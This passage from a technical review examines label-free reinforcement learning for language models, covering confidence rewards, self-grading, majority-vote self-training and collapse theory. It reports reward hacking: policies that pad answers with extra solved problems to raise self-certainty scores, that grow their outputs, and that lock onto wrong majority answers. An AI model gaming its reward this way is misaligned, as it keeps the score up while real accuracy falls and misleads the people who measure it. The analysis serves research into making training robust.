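| True answers | 67.1% | 31.5% |
| Self-certainty | 66.5% | 38.5% |
| Gradient norm | 69.8% | 40.4% |

When Wen and colleagues removed the length correction, Qwen2.5-3B's answers kept growing. Its accuracy on grade-school arithmetic was 0.08% instead of 81.8%, and its coding scores were zero. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only about 1.5 points in mathematics. In the 3B run, the policy hacked an internal signal, with no learned reward model involved. Mathematics benchmarks made the failure obvious, but a similar flaw in open-ended writing could go unnoticed for much longer. Wen and colleagues say it is unclear how well their method transfers to dialogue or long-form text.

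### A reward in the logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a powerful general reward model. Their proof uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour.

The raw material is the model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The proof treats a token's logit as the total reward to expect from choosing that token and continuing well. Subtracting the reward still to come leaves the reward for the token itself. *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on this idea, gives the formula. Without discounting of later rewards, it is

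$$r(s_t,y_t)=f(s_t,y_t)-V(s_{t+1}),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{j}\exp f(s,j)$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far, $y_t$ the next token and $f$ its logit.

Adding up these rewards over an answer of $T$ tokens gives a revealing result. The model's log-probability for a token is $f(s_t,y_t)-V(s_t)$, so all the $V$ terms between the first and the last cancel. If $V$ is zero after the final token, the total is

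$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,y_t)=V(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

$V(s_1)$ depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect how GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. This reward therefore ranks whole answers the same way as the sequence-probability reward in the mathematics experiments, and it also prefers short answers. The two rewards differ on individual tokens, which might help training identify the parts of an answer that deserve credit.

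According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. Internet text fits that assumption poorly. A base model scores likely continuations highly, even though they may be as unhelpful as Llama 3.1 405B Base's digression into gambling law. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) also uses log-probability as the reward in its theory, and each update shifts probability towards answers that are already likely under the model.

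### Asking the model to grade itself

The older approach is to have the model grade its own answers in words. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that a frozen reward model can't improve during training, and that human preferences may limit how good it can become. In their method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, grades each one, and trains on the resulting preferences with Direct Preference Optimization. The updated model then repeats the process.

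After three rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. Yuan and colleagues report that the model also became better at grading.

Later measurements suggest that the improvement in grading doesn't last. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) compared models' verdicts with human ones. For self-rewarding with length control, agreement over four rounds was 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%. With the paper's own method, in which the model also judges its own judgements, agreement rose from 57.7% to 66.6% and then fell to 63.0%. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that a judge that stops improving leads to reward hacking. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that self-rewarding did poorly in mathematics, where confidence rewards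 have done best.

Self-grading, at least, has been tested directly on safety. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own judgments of answers to safety prompts and used GPT-5 as an outside assessor. Over three rounds, answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2%.

That success depended on how well the model could judge at the start, when its verdicts matched GPT-5's on 84.8% of its own answers. Zhu and colleagues then lowered this agreement by flipping some of the correct verdicts. With initial agreement at about 81%, quality rose by only 0.3 points, and at 72% it fell by 13.3 points. Most of that fall occurred because the judge changed with the policy. After the first update, quality dropped another 12.8 points with a changing judge, but only 0.1 with a frozen one. The initial agreement needed for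 quality to improve varies with the model and the task, and random flips may do more or less harm than a real judge's consistent mistakes.

### Preferences that training left behind

The main objection to intrinsic rewards, that they can't add preferences the model lacks, applies to all these signals. If a hospital wants an assistant never to reveal a test result before a doctor has discussed it with the patient, a few hundred comparisons by its staff would show the rule, but the model can't learn it from internal signals. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment on predicting individuals' choices supports this objection, because rewarding confidence barely improved accuracy.

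Defenders of internal signals can reply that earlier training may have taught the model a great deal about what people approve of. Its training text includes many reviews, corrections and arguments about manners, and a model that predicts such text well must learn many of the preferences behind it. The RewardBench result partly supports this reply, since Qwen3 8B's stable rank agreed with 84% of the benchmark's preferences without any training for the task. Most users also want many of the same things, such as clear answers that address the question.

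A model that grades itself could even follow the hospital's rule if the grading prompt stated it. Tang and Yang count it as an advantage that stable rank needs no grading instructions, but this also means that a developer can't add a new preference by changing the instructions.

The reply is weaker for *SR-GRPO* than it first appears, because the experiments don't isolate what pretraining contributes. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had been instruction-tuned before Tang and Yang trained it, so its hidden states may partly reflect human feedback that its developers had collected. Repeating the experiment with base models would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning.

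### Ranking well and withstanding optimisation

Even a signal that captures people's preferences fairly well may fail as a training target. RewardBench covers only a fixed set of answers, like the held-out comparisons for a reward model. Choosing the best of 16 answers applies only slight optimisation pressure, with a KL divergence of about 1.8 from the original policy. Neither test shows what happens when a policy keeps moving towards high scores.

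An error that barely lowers a signal's benchmark accuracy can still take over the policy's output. Suppose one answer in a thousand has some strange feature that the signal overrates by 2 points. RewardBench contains 5,970 answers, so about six would have the feature. If all six led to wrong predictions, accuracy would fall by 0.2 percentage points. But under the exact solution of the training objective with β = 0.2, the extra 2 points would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Answers with the feature would go from 0.1% of the policy's output to about 96%.

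Learned judges have already failed in this way. A Qwen2.5 72B judge did well on a standard benchmark but accepted most near-empty responses. An internal signal with 84% accuracy therefore needs a test like the one Gao and colleagues gave reward models, in which training continues well past the first gains and people, or a much stronger judge, assess the answers at several points. The closest test in *SR-GRPO* is its WildBench rating, which covers only the finished models.

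## The case that self-reward only amplifies what the model already believes

Majority votes, confidence scores and stable rank all come from the model's existing weights. Sceptics argue that rewarding them can't teach the model anything new and can only make it surer of the answers it already prefers, which helps on problems where those answers are right and hurts where they are wrong.

The mathematics and experiments mostly support this claim when a model trains on one problem at a time. But language models usually train on thousands of problems together, and an update for one problem changes the answers to others. Training can then make a model more accurate than its initial majority answers, or replace correct majority answers with wrong ones.

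### Sharpening

A model that trains only on its own output gets no outside information about which answers are right, yet self-training often raises accuracy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this by the difference between scoring an answer and finding one. A model can easily calculate the probability it gives to any particular answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can take impossibly long in the worst case.

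Even choosing the most likely token at every step can miss the most likely full answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A has two equally likely continuations, so each full answer starting with A has a probability of 0.3. B has one continuation with a probability of 0.9, which gives a full answer with a probability of 0.36. Choosing the most likely token at each step starts with A, so it can't reach that answer.

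Sharpening means shifting a model's probability towards the answers that the model itself scores highest. Huang and colleagues mainly study the simplest such score, the log-probability of the whole answer under the original model. With the usual KL penalty of strength β, the best policy raises every original probability to a power and renormalises:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

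If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, setting β = 1 squares and renormalizes these probabilities, which raises the most likely answer to 66%. Setting β = 0.1 raises it to 99.6%, but the ranking of the answers never changes.

Whether amplifying a model's existing beliefs helps depends on whether its most likely answers are good. Huang and colleagues say this isn't guaranteed in advance, but they found some evidence for it. They sampled 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often worked better than choosing the most likely token at every step. On the MATH benchmark, correct solutions from one of the models, Phi-3.5 Mini, had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

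They also prove a limit on how few samples a model can use to sharpen itself. If its most likely answer has a probability of one in a thousand, it needs roughly a thousand samples to see that answer once. In the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and scores the samples needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this figure. A method that deliberately explores during training can sometimes need fewer.

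What a model "already believes" depends on whether it is measured by majority vote or by sequence probability, because the model's most likely text doesn't always contain its most common final answer. Suppose 60 different derivations, each with a probability of 1%, reach the right answer, one short, wrong derivation has a probability of 5%, and the remaining 35% is scattered over other wrong answers. A majority vote over enough rollouts picks the right answer. But sharpening on sequence probability with β = 0.5 cubes the probabilities, which makes the single wrong derivation about twice as likely as all 60 right ones together.

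### A majority vote on one problem

He and colleagues work out what sharpening means for a majority-vote reward. Suppose each update maximises the reward minus a KL penalty, measured from the policy just before that update. By the exact solution of the training objective, every rollout with the majority answer gains a factor of exp(1/β) before renormalising, and the others gain nothing. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, one full update gives

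$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

The odds of the majority answer rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β = 1. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time:

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
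| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Three updates have turned a lead of five percentage points into a near-certainty. If the 40% answer had been correct, the same updates would have raised accuracy from 40% to 93%.

The update also keeps the relative probabilities of the rollouts that reach the majority answer, so if a fifth of them use faulty reasoning before training, a fifth still do afterward.

In the theorem of He et al., the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1 as the updates repeat. If this happened on every test problem, the model's final accuracy would equal its initial majority-vote accuracy.

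They only sketch how the argument extends to other intrinsic rewards. The sketch assumes that a more probable answer always earns a higher reward, and they acknowledge that self-certainty violates this assumption. Token entropy, which the sketch also covers, seems to violate it too, because two answers that differ only in their last token can have different probabilities but always have the same entropy score.

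### What the theorem assumes

The main text of the paper assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises with every update. Under these assumptions, the probability approaches 1 geometrically by the theorem, and the gap to 1 shrinks by a factor of exp(−1/β) with each update.

The assumptions aren't enough for that conclusion. For example, a probability that goes from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on keeps rising but never passes 0.5. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. Under that condition the probability approaches 1, but the stated rate requires every update to reach its optimum. If each update covers only 1% of the distance and β = 1, the gap between the probability and 1 eventually shrinks by about 0.6% per update instead of 63%.

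One inequality in the proof is also reversed. The proof applies the fastest rate of shrinking throughout, but that rate holds only near the end. In the table above, the probability outside the majority answer shrinks by factors of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41, which gradually approach exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. The error doesn't affect the limit, because the majority answer's probability never falls below its starting value, which guarantees a slower but still geometric rate.

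The assumption of a stable majority held when He et al. tested it on four problems with 1,024 rollouts per update. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. The assumption is more doubtful for their ordinary training runs, which used only eight rollouts per problem. In the example with a wrong answer at 40% and the right one at 35%, the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one in about 36% of eight-rollout samples and ties with it in another 16%. Chance early in training could therefore put the right answer ahead permanently, or turn a correct majority into a wrong one.

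Finally, the theorem measures the KL penalty from the current policy at each step, so the reference moves with the model. Standard training measures it from a frozen copy of the initial model. With a frozen reference and a stable majority, the optimum reweights the initial model's answers only once. In the example, the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64 and stays there with further training.

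A frozen reference protects the model only if the penalty is strong. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards, β must be at least 0.38 to keep that wrong answer below 90%, and the same penalty would also keep a correct majority answer below 90%. He and colleagues used no KL penalty in their default runs, and adding one with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. The delay may have been short because, under the formula, a single tilt with β = 0.005 multiplies the majority's odds by exp(200).

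He et al. prove a theorem describing how a model converges on one answer to a single problem. Convergence is harmless if that answer is right, so the theorem doesn't prove their claim that collapse is inevitable. Their experiments support the claim better. They varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts, and performance eventually fell under nearly all settings. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through 17,000 problems. These results show a strong pattern of collapse for the models and large datasets they tested, but they also found exceptions, most clearly when the dataset was small.

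### Evidence from individual problems

He and colleagues tested whether self-reward corrects answers or only reinforces them by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, for 100 updates per problem. The reward was the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens. They then checked the answer the model gave when it always picked the most likely token.

On 22 of the 25 problems, training only made the model more confident in that answer, which stayed right or stayed wrong. Two answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct from early on, even though the model's token-by-token answer was wrong. This is the kind of hidden knowledge Huang and colleagues describe.

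Training on a problem where the reward usually favors wrong answers can still improve the model's answers to other problems. He and colleagues trained the model on each of six problems where the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. In every case, the model's answers to two problems outside the training data went from wrong to right. However, these were the same two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

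A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. It used 32 problems on which a wrong answer won a vote of 64 rollouts, each time with more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of majority-vote training, every label on those problems was wrong, and the model had become more certain of its wrong answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 nevertheless improved.

Training can even beat the supposed ceiling, as it did in Zuo and colleagues' run on AMC. He and colleagues compared the initial majority vote over 1,024 rollouts with the average accuracy of single answers after majority-vote training on the same test questions:

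| Model | Initial majority vote | Single answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

They say the questions came from AIME 2024, but Zuo and colleagues reported only 40.2% for the 7B model on that test after similar training, so either the test or the setup must have been different. Either way, a model whose majority answers never changed couldn't have scored 17 points above its own original majority vote. Some of its wrong majority answers must have become right, presumably because training on some problems improved its answers to others.

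The gain is consistent with the point about information, because the model still received no answers from outside. A model may be able to solve a problem by a method it rarely uses. If training on other problems makes that method more common, the model's accuracy can rise above the initial vote without outside answers.

### More problems make collapse more likely

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step.

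The runs with 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, while all those with 512 or more showed reward hacking. When the three smallest sizes were repeated with three random seeds, the runs on 32 problems never collapsed and the runs on 512 always did. No sizes between 128 and 512 were tested, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range for this model and setup.

The single-problem theory doesn't explain this result, and on a simple reading it predicts the opposite. In 600 steps, the model sees each of 32 problems 600 times, but each of 512 problems about 38 times, so training on the smaller set sharpens the model's answers to each problem much further. The share of problems where the majority answer is wrong should be similar in random subsets of any size. If locking in those wrong answers caused collapse, the run on 32 problems should collapse first. Instead, its vote reward quickly approached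 1 while its accuracy on the same problems stayed high.

He and colleagues suggest that a small dataset leads the model to memorise isolated answers, whereas a large one shifts its behaviour everywhere. As evidence, they report a KL divergence from the initial model of 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512. These numbers are probably averages per token, since raising a single answer's probability from 40% to nearly 100% takes a divergence of at least 0.92 over whole answers. A factor of two seems small for the difference between a stable run and a collapsed one, so the direction of the shift may matter more than its size.

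### A bias that every problem shares

In the October 2026 preprint *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding attributes the effect to parameters that many problems share. Suppose one direction in a model's parameters makes small whole numbers slightly more likely as answers. Every problem on which a small whole number wins the vote pushes the model further in that direction. A parameter that matters for only one problem gets a useful update only when that problem comes up, so its updates become less frequent as more problems are added, while the shared direction gets a signal at every step.

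Ding's model reduces each problem to two possible answers, + and −. The probability of + is p, and the logit z is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The model samples three answers and rewards those that match the majority. With the simplest policy-gradient method, three + answers push the logit up by 1 − p, and three − answers push it down by p. Two-to-one splits cancel out on average. The average push, or drift, is therefore

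$$F=p^3(1-p)-(1-p)^3p=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The drift is zero when p = 0.5 and otherwise moves the model towards its current majority answer to the problem. With GRPO, the drift for three samples is √2 times the same formula.

To connect the problems, Ding splits each logit into a part of its own and a shared part:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

Only problem i uses the parameter u_i, while every problem uses v. The number λ sets how strongly the shared parameter affects the answers.

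Suppose the model has a logit of 0.5 on problem A, so it answers + with a probability of 62%, and a logit of −0.5 on problem B, so it answers − with the same probability. The two problems push v equally hard in opposite directions, so the pushes cancel. If chance raises both logits by 0.1, A's upward push grows from 0.058 to 0.067, while B's downward push shrinks to 0.047. The net push moves v further up, which raises both logits again.

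This feedback works only while problems are undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79. Beyond that range, the drift weakens as a problem becomes more certain, so a shared shift dies away. The shared shift therefore has to become large enough to flip answers before each problem's own sharpening moves that problem out of the range. With N problems, each u_i gets 1/N of the training signal, so sharpening takes N times as long. The shared shift grows at a rate proportional to λ², regardless of N.

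The shared shift wins when the number of problems exceeds roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G},\qquad G=\ln\frac{F_{\text{edge}}}{F_{\text{start}}}$$

Here δ is the size of the initial random shift, F_start is the drift at the problems' initial confidence, and F_edge is the drift at the edge of the undecided range. F_edge is about 0.096. If every problem starts with a logit of either 0.5 or −0.5, F_start is about 0.058 and G is about 0.51.

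In simulations of the model, the threshold for λ²NG is about 2.6, which replaces ln(1/δ). The critical number of problems is then 2.6/(0.04 × 0.514), or about 126, when λ = 0.2, and about 506 when λ = 0.1.

These numbers closely resemble the sizes in the experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but the two values of λ are illustrative and weren't measured from a language model. Any λ between about 0.1 and 0.2 would put the threshold between 128 and 512. The formula is consistent with He and colleagues' result but didn't predict it.

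The simulations, which included random sampling and small batches, closely matched the formula. When Ding increased λ from 0.035 to 0.28, the critical number fell from 5,750 to 60. Starting with more confident problems raised the critical number, and when all the problems started outside the undecided range, none flipped, even in much longer runs. Increasing the batch size from 8 to 128 only about doubled the critical number. These tests check the mathematics of the simplified model, but they can't show that a language model works the same way.

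In the simulations, the initial majority answer was correct for 80% of problems. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near 80%, as the single-problem theory predicts. Above it, every problem converged on the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%. Collapse therefore did more than amplify the model's initial beliefs, because the majority answer changed from correct to incorrect on many problems. This violates the assumption in He and colleagues' theorem that the majority never changes.

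Shared parameters can also help prevent collapse. If becoming surer of one problem makes the model surer of its current answers to the others, every problem leaves the undecided range sooner. In Ding's simulations with λ = 0.1, a strong enough link between problems prevented collapse at every size tested, up to 32,768 problems, so more data doesn't have to cause collapse.

### Tests on a small Transformer

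Ding also trained a two-layer Transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network used in language models. Given six digits, it had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training on labeled examples, it got between 82% and 92% of new inputs right. Ding then trained it on majority votes over three sampled answers.

To test whether collapse needs a shared direction, Ding built a version of the network that can't have a simple bias towards one answer. It processes the digits once in their original order and once with the two halves swapped, then subtracts the second output from the first, so anything that raises both outputs equally cancels out. In some runs, Ding put a shared bias back in. Each of the 924 runs used between 16 and 2,048 training problems, and a run counted as collapsed if the network's answers became heavily lopsided.

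| Network | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 190 of 252 |
| Shared bias removed | 0 of 168 |
| Weak shared bias put back | 132 of 168 |
| Strong shared bias put back | 335 of 336 |

The last three rows give the most convincing comparison. The ordinary network differs in other ways, including a much weaker protective link between problems, but putting the bias back left that link almost unchanged. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse in a real network. The subtraction also builds in the fact that swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer in this task, a symmetry that mathematics problems lack.

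The ordinary network also collapsed more often with more problems. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more. Lowering the network's initial confidence increased the number of collapses too.

The theory was much worse at predicting individual results. Ding measured the shared and protective links in each network before training on votes and used them to simulate the outcome. For each combination of network and dataset size, the simulation predicted whether most runs would collapse. It was right 71% of the time, but always predicting collapse would have been right 73% of the time. The simulation ranked runs by risk fairly well, giving a collapsed run a higher risk than a stable one about 87% of the time. But it underestimated the overall risk, predicting 46% on average when 71% of the runs collapsed.

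One ordinary network started so confident that the theory predicted almost no growth of a shared bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The theory's predictions can fail partly because it treats the links between problems as fixed. In one network, the protective link shrank to about a sixth of its original strength in the first pass through the data. The links changed less in the ordinary networks, so something else must explain their unexpected collapses. A network can therefore collapse even if its predicted risk was low before training.

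Ding tested no pretrained language model, citing limited computing resources, but the results of He et al. fit the prediction that less confident models collapse sooner. Their base version of Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40, earlier than a fine-tuned version that started with lower entropy. On the large dataset, their groups of 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and groups of 16 within 220, while groups of eight or fewer stayed stable for the whole pass. This seems to conflict with Ding's simulations, where going from three samples to 16 made collapse less likely by raising the critical number from about 540 to about 1,560 problems. Both findings may hold, because a larger group also pushes the model harder with each update, which could speed up collapse once the dataset is well above the critical number.

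A better test would measure the shared links in a small language model, predict its critical number of problems, and train it on datasets just below and just above that number. It would also need to check whether the collapsed model gives similar answers to different problems, as Ding's theory predicts, because accuracy could also fall if the model settled on a separate wrong answer for each problem.

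### Rewarding balanced answers

If a shared bias causes collapse, a developer could try to counter it directly. Ding adds a bonus for variety across problems. The bonus depends on the entropy of the answers pooled over a whole batch, so it is largest when + and − are equally common in the batch. The model can still become certain about each problem, as long as its answers balance out across the batch.

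In the two-answer simulations, a bonus with a weight of at least 0.5 prevented collapse on every tested dataset of up to 8,192 problems. With these weights, accuracy stayed at 78% in the runs that started with logits of 0.5.

In the Transformer, the bonus removed the lopsided answers but did not preserve accuracy. Ding defined collapse by lopsided answers, and by that definition seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, two of eight with a weight of 0.25, and none of 24 with weights of 0.5 or more. But accuracy in the balanced runs still fell to around chance. The networks had become very confident in a rule that split the inputs evenly but was unrelated to the sums. These runs did collapse in the more usual sense, in which the reward nears its maximum while accuracy falls sharply.

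Ding's explanation is that the network has many shared directions, and the bonus blocks only the one that moves every answer the same way. Another direction might push the answers on half the inputs towards + and the other half towards −. The pooled answers stay balanced, so the bonus doesn't block it. Once the uniform bias is gone, the strongest remaining direction takes over.

A complete fix would have to suppress every shared direction that doesn't agree with the model's current answers, and even that would protect the wrong answers along with the right ones. The bonus also assumes that the true answers are balanced, as they were in the digit task. Ding warns against using it where they are very uneven, because it would reward the model for giving rare answers too often.

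## Whether a reward that changes with the policy resists exploitation

A frozen judge's errors stay the same throughout training, which gives a policy plenty of time to find them. A confidence reward can instead come from the policy's current weights, which change after every update. Zhao and colleagues claim that this "prevents" exploitation. If they are right, an intrinsic reward is safer than a frozen judge and also uses fewer resources. But several other groups have taken rewards from the current policy and seen accuracy collapse.

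### A frozen scorer and an updated one

Zhao and colleagues trained a policy on self-certainty in two runs. A frozen copy of the starting model scored every rollout in one run, while the current policy scored its own rollouts in the other. Each update used 224 rollouts, a quarter as many as in their main experiment.

With the frozen scorer, the policy began exploiting the reward around update 100. After answering the question, it added another problem that it had already solved. Its answers suddenly became much longer, and its accuracy collapsed. With the updated scorer, training stayed stable.

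Adding a solved problem to an answer can raise its self-certainty score because the score is an average over all the tokens. Suppose the real answer averages 20, and an equally long solved problem, full of predictable text, averages 26. Together they average 23, so the padded answer scores higher than the real answer alone.

That arithmetic does not depend on the scorer being frozen, and Zhao and colleagues say little about why updating it should help, beyond noting that the reward evolves with the policy. Updating may help because training also increases the policy's confidence in its ordinary answers. Once those answers also average 26, adding a solved problem no longer raises the score. A frozen copy might still score the ordinary answer at 20 and the solved problem at 26, so padding would still raise the score.

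Updating the scorer along with the policy can fail to prevent exploitation. Zhao and colleagues used an updated scorer in their first attempt at training Qwen2.5-7B, and training collapsed as the model increasingly went on to unrelated problems. This behaviour was almost the same as the exploit in the frozen-scorer run, and they fixed it without changing how they computed the reward. Raising the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.000003 was enough to make the 7B model deteriorate after a brief improvement.

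Updating a learned reward model also helped in *Cooper*, but those updates used reference answers, whereas updating a confidence score adds no outside information.

### Optimising certainty directly

Zhao and colleagues also tried using self-certainty as a loss, training the model to increase it directly instead of using it to compare rollouts. Accuracy rose at first, but then the model collapsed. Training with GRPO on the same score remained stable.

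The gradient explains much of the difference. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, derive it for a single prediction over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_j}=p(j)-\frac{1}{V}$$

For four tokens with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the gradients of the reward with respect to their logits are 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. The likely tokens become likelier and the unlikely ones less likely, whether or not the answer is right, so the model can raise its score without writing anything different.

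GRPO is less prone to this shortcut. Self-certainty doesn't depend on which token the model then samples, so one-token answers to the same problem would all get the same score, and GRPO would make no update. In longer answers, some early choices lead to passages where the model is more confident. GRPO mainly makes those choices more likely, whereas the direct loss raises the model's confidence in whatever it has written.

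*No Free Lunch* proves that training on self-certainty lowers entropy, but the proof uses the gradient of the score itself, so it describes the direct loss better than GRPO. GRPO is slower than optimising the score directly, but it can still degrade the model if the most certain text is repetitive or skips the reasoning.

### How long the runs lasted

The conflicting results come from runs of very different lengths. Zhao and colleagues' stable runs made one or two passes through the 7,500 MATH problems. The exploit appeared sooner in their frozen-scorer run. If that run used seven rollouts per problem, like the main run, each update covered 32 problems, and the exploit appeared after about 3,200, less than halfway through the first pass.

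He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 17,000 problems of DAPO-17k, always with rewards from the current policy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) used 6,753 programming problems. Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song worked on both that study and the original self-certainty reward.

| Run | Problems per update | Updates | Passes through the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
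| Zhao and colleagues, main run | 128 | 58 | 1.0 | Stable |
| Zhao and colleagues, longer run | 128 | About 117 | 2.0 | Stayed near its peak |
| *No Free Lunch* | 128 | 80 | 1.4 | Usually declined after about update 20 |
| Jin and colleagues, self-certainty | 64 | 200 | 1.9 | Severe decline |
| He and colleagues, most stable settings | About 68 | About 1,000 | About 4 | Collapsed |

The number of passes over the dataset is the number of updates times the batch size, divided by the size of the dataset. For He and colleagues, the batch size is instead calculated from their figure of roughly four passes.

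Run length accounts for much of the apparent conflict between Zhao and colleagues' results and those of He and colleagues. Two passes through MATH cover 15,000 problems, about as many as the 17,000 in one pass through DAPO-17k. Over that single pass, He and colleagues found that self-certainty declined gradually but did not collapse. Their run of 1,000 updates appears to have used majority voting, their default reward, so it doesn't show when self-certainty would have failed.

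Run length can't explain the conflict with *No Free Lunch*, which used the same dataset, the same number of problems per update and, in one case, the same model.

### Decline within a single pass

Zhang and colleagues trained several models on self-certainty and on two entropy rewards. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 for self-certainty and token entropy:

| Model and reward | Start | Update 20 | Update 40 | Update 60 | Update 80 |
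|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, token entropy | 52.4% | 54.0% | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Qwen3-1.7B, self-certainty | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, token entropy | 58.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, self-certainty | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, token entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
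| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

With self-certainty as the reward, three of the four models ended up performing worse than when they started. The model with extensive training in mathematics kept improving. Token entropy did much better than self-certainty on the Qwen3 models, although Zhao and colleagues had found self-certainty more stable. On this benchmark, not every reward degraded performance below the starting model, although the abstract of *No Free Lunch* says that performance falls that far.

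The most direct comparison is between two papers' results for Qwen2.5-3B trained with self-certainty for one pass over the data. Zhao and colleagues report 61.2% on MATH500 and 79.2% on grade-school arithmetic after 58 updates. Zhang and colleagues report 49.6% and 70.1% after 60 updates.

Small differences in the setup may be responsible. Zhang and colleagues used different training software and eight rollouts per problem instead of seven. They adopted Zhao and colleagues' prompt, but their printed version omits the original's instruction for this model to stop as soon as it had given its answer. That omission could matter a lot if the main exploit is continuing past the answer. The original paper's main text and appendix also differ by a factor of ten on both the learning rate and the strength of the KL penalty, so another group could follow the paper and still train much faster than Zhao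 and colleagues did.

Whatever the cause, a reward that holds up in one lab and fails in another under nearly the same conditions isn't robust. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still says it "remains unsettled" when label-free training works.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to models using fewer "transitional words". They list 14, including "but", "wait", "check" and "perhaps", which tend to appear where the reasoning could go several ways. The model is usually unsure at these points, so a confidence reward discourages these words. Over 80 updates with self-certainty as the reward, their frequency fell by more than half in Qwen2.5-3B and by over a third in Qwen3-1.7B.

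In one example, Qwen3-1.7B has to find the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training with the token-entropy reward, the model gets the right answer but keeps reconsidering it until it reaches the length limit. After 40 updates, it solves the problem correctly and briefly. After 80, it simplifies the powers correctly but adds the x terms incorrectly and gives the wrong answer without checking it.

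Qwen2.5-3B also lost some of its ability to solve problems. Before training on self-certainty, it got 291 MATH500 problems right, counting those with badly formatted answers. It got 289 right after 20 updates and 261 after 40. (The paper gives the last figure as 235, apparently because it swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

The loss of transitional words is a plausible explanation for the fall in accuracy, but the timing doesn't fit neatly. In Qwen2.5-3B, most of the decline in their use happened in the first 20 updates, while accuracy was rising. Their frequency then barely changed as accuracy fell by 13 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that expressing fewer doubts helps an underconfident model at first and later makes it overconfident. That could be right, but it is hard to test from these figures because it uses the same change to explain both the rise and the fall. A better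 test would be to encourage the model to use these words during training and see whether accuracy holds up.

### How five rewards fail

He et al. compared five rewards on the same model and data, tuning the settings separately for each. The failures fell into three patterns.

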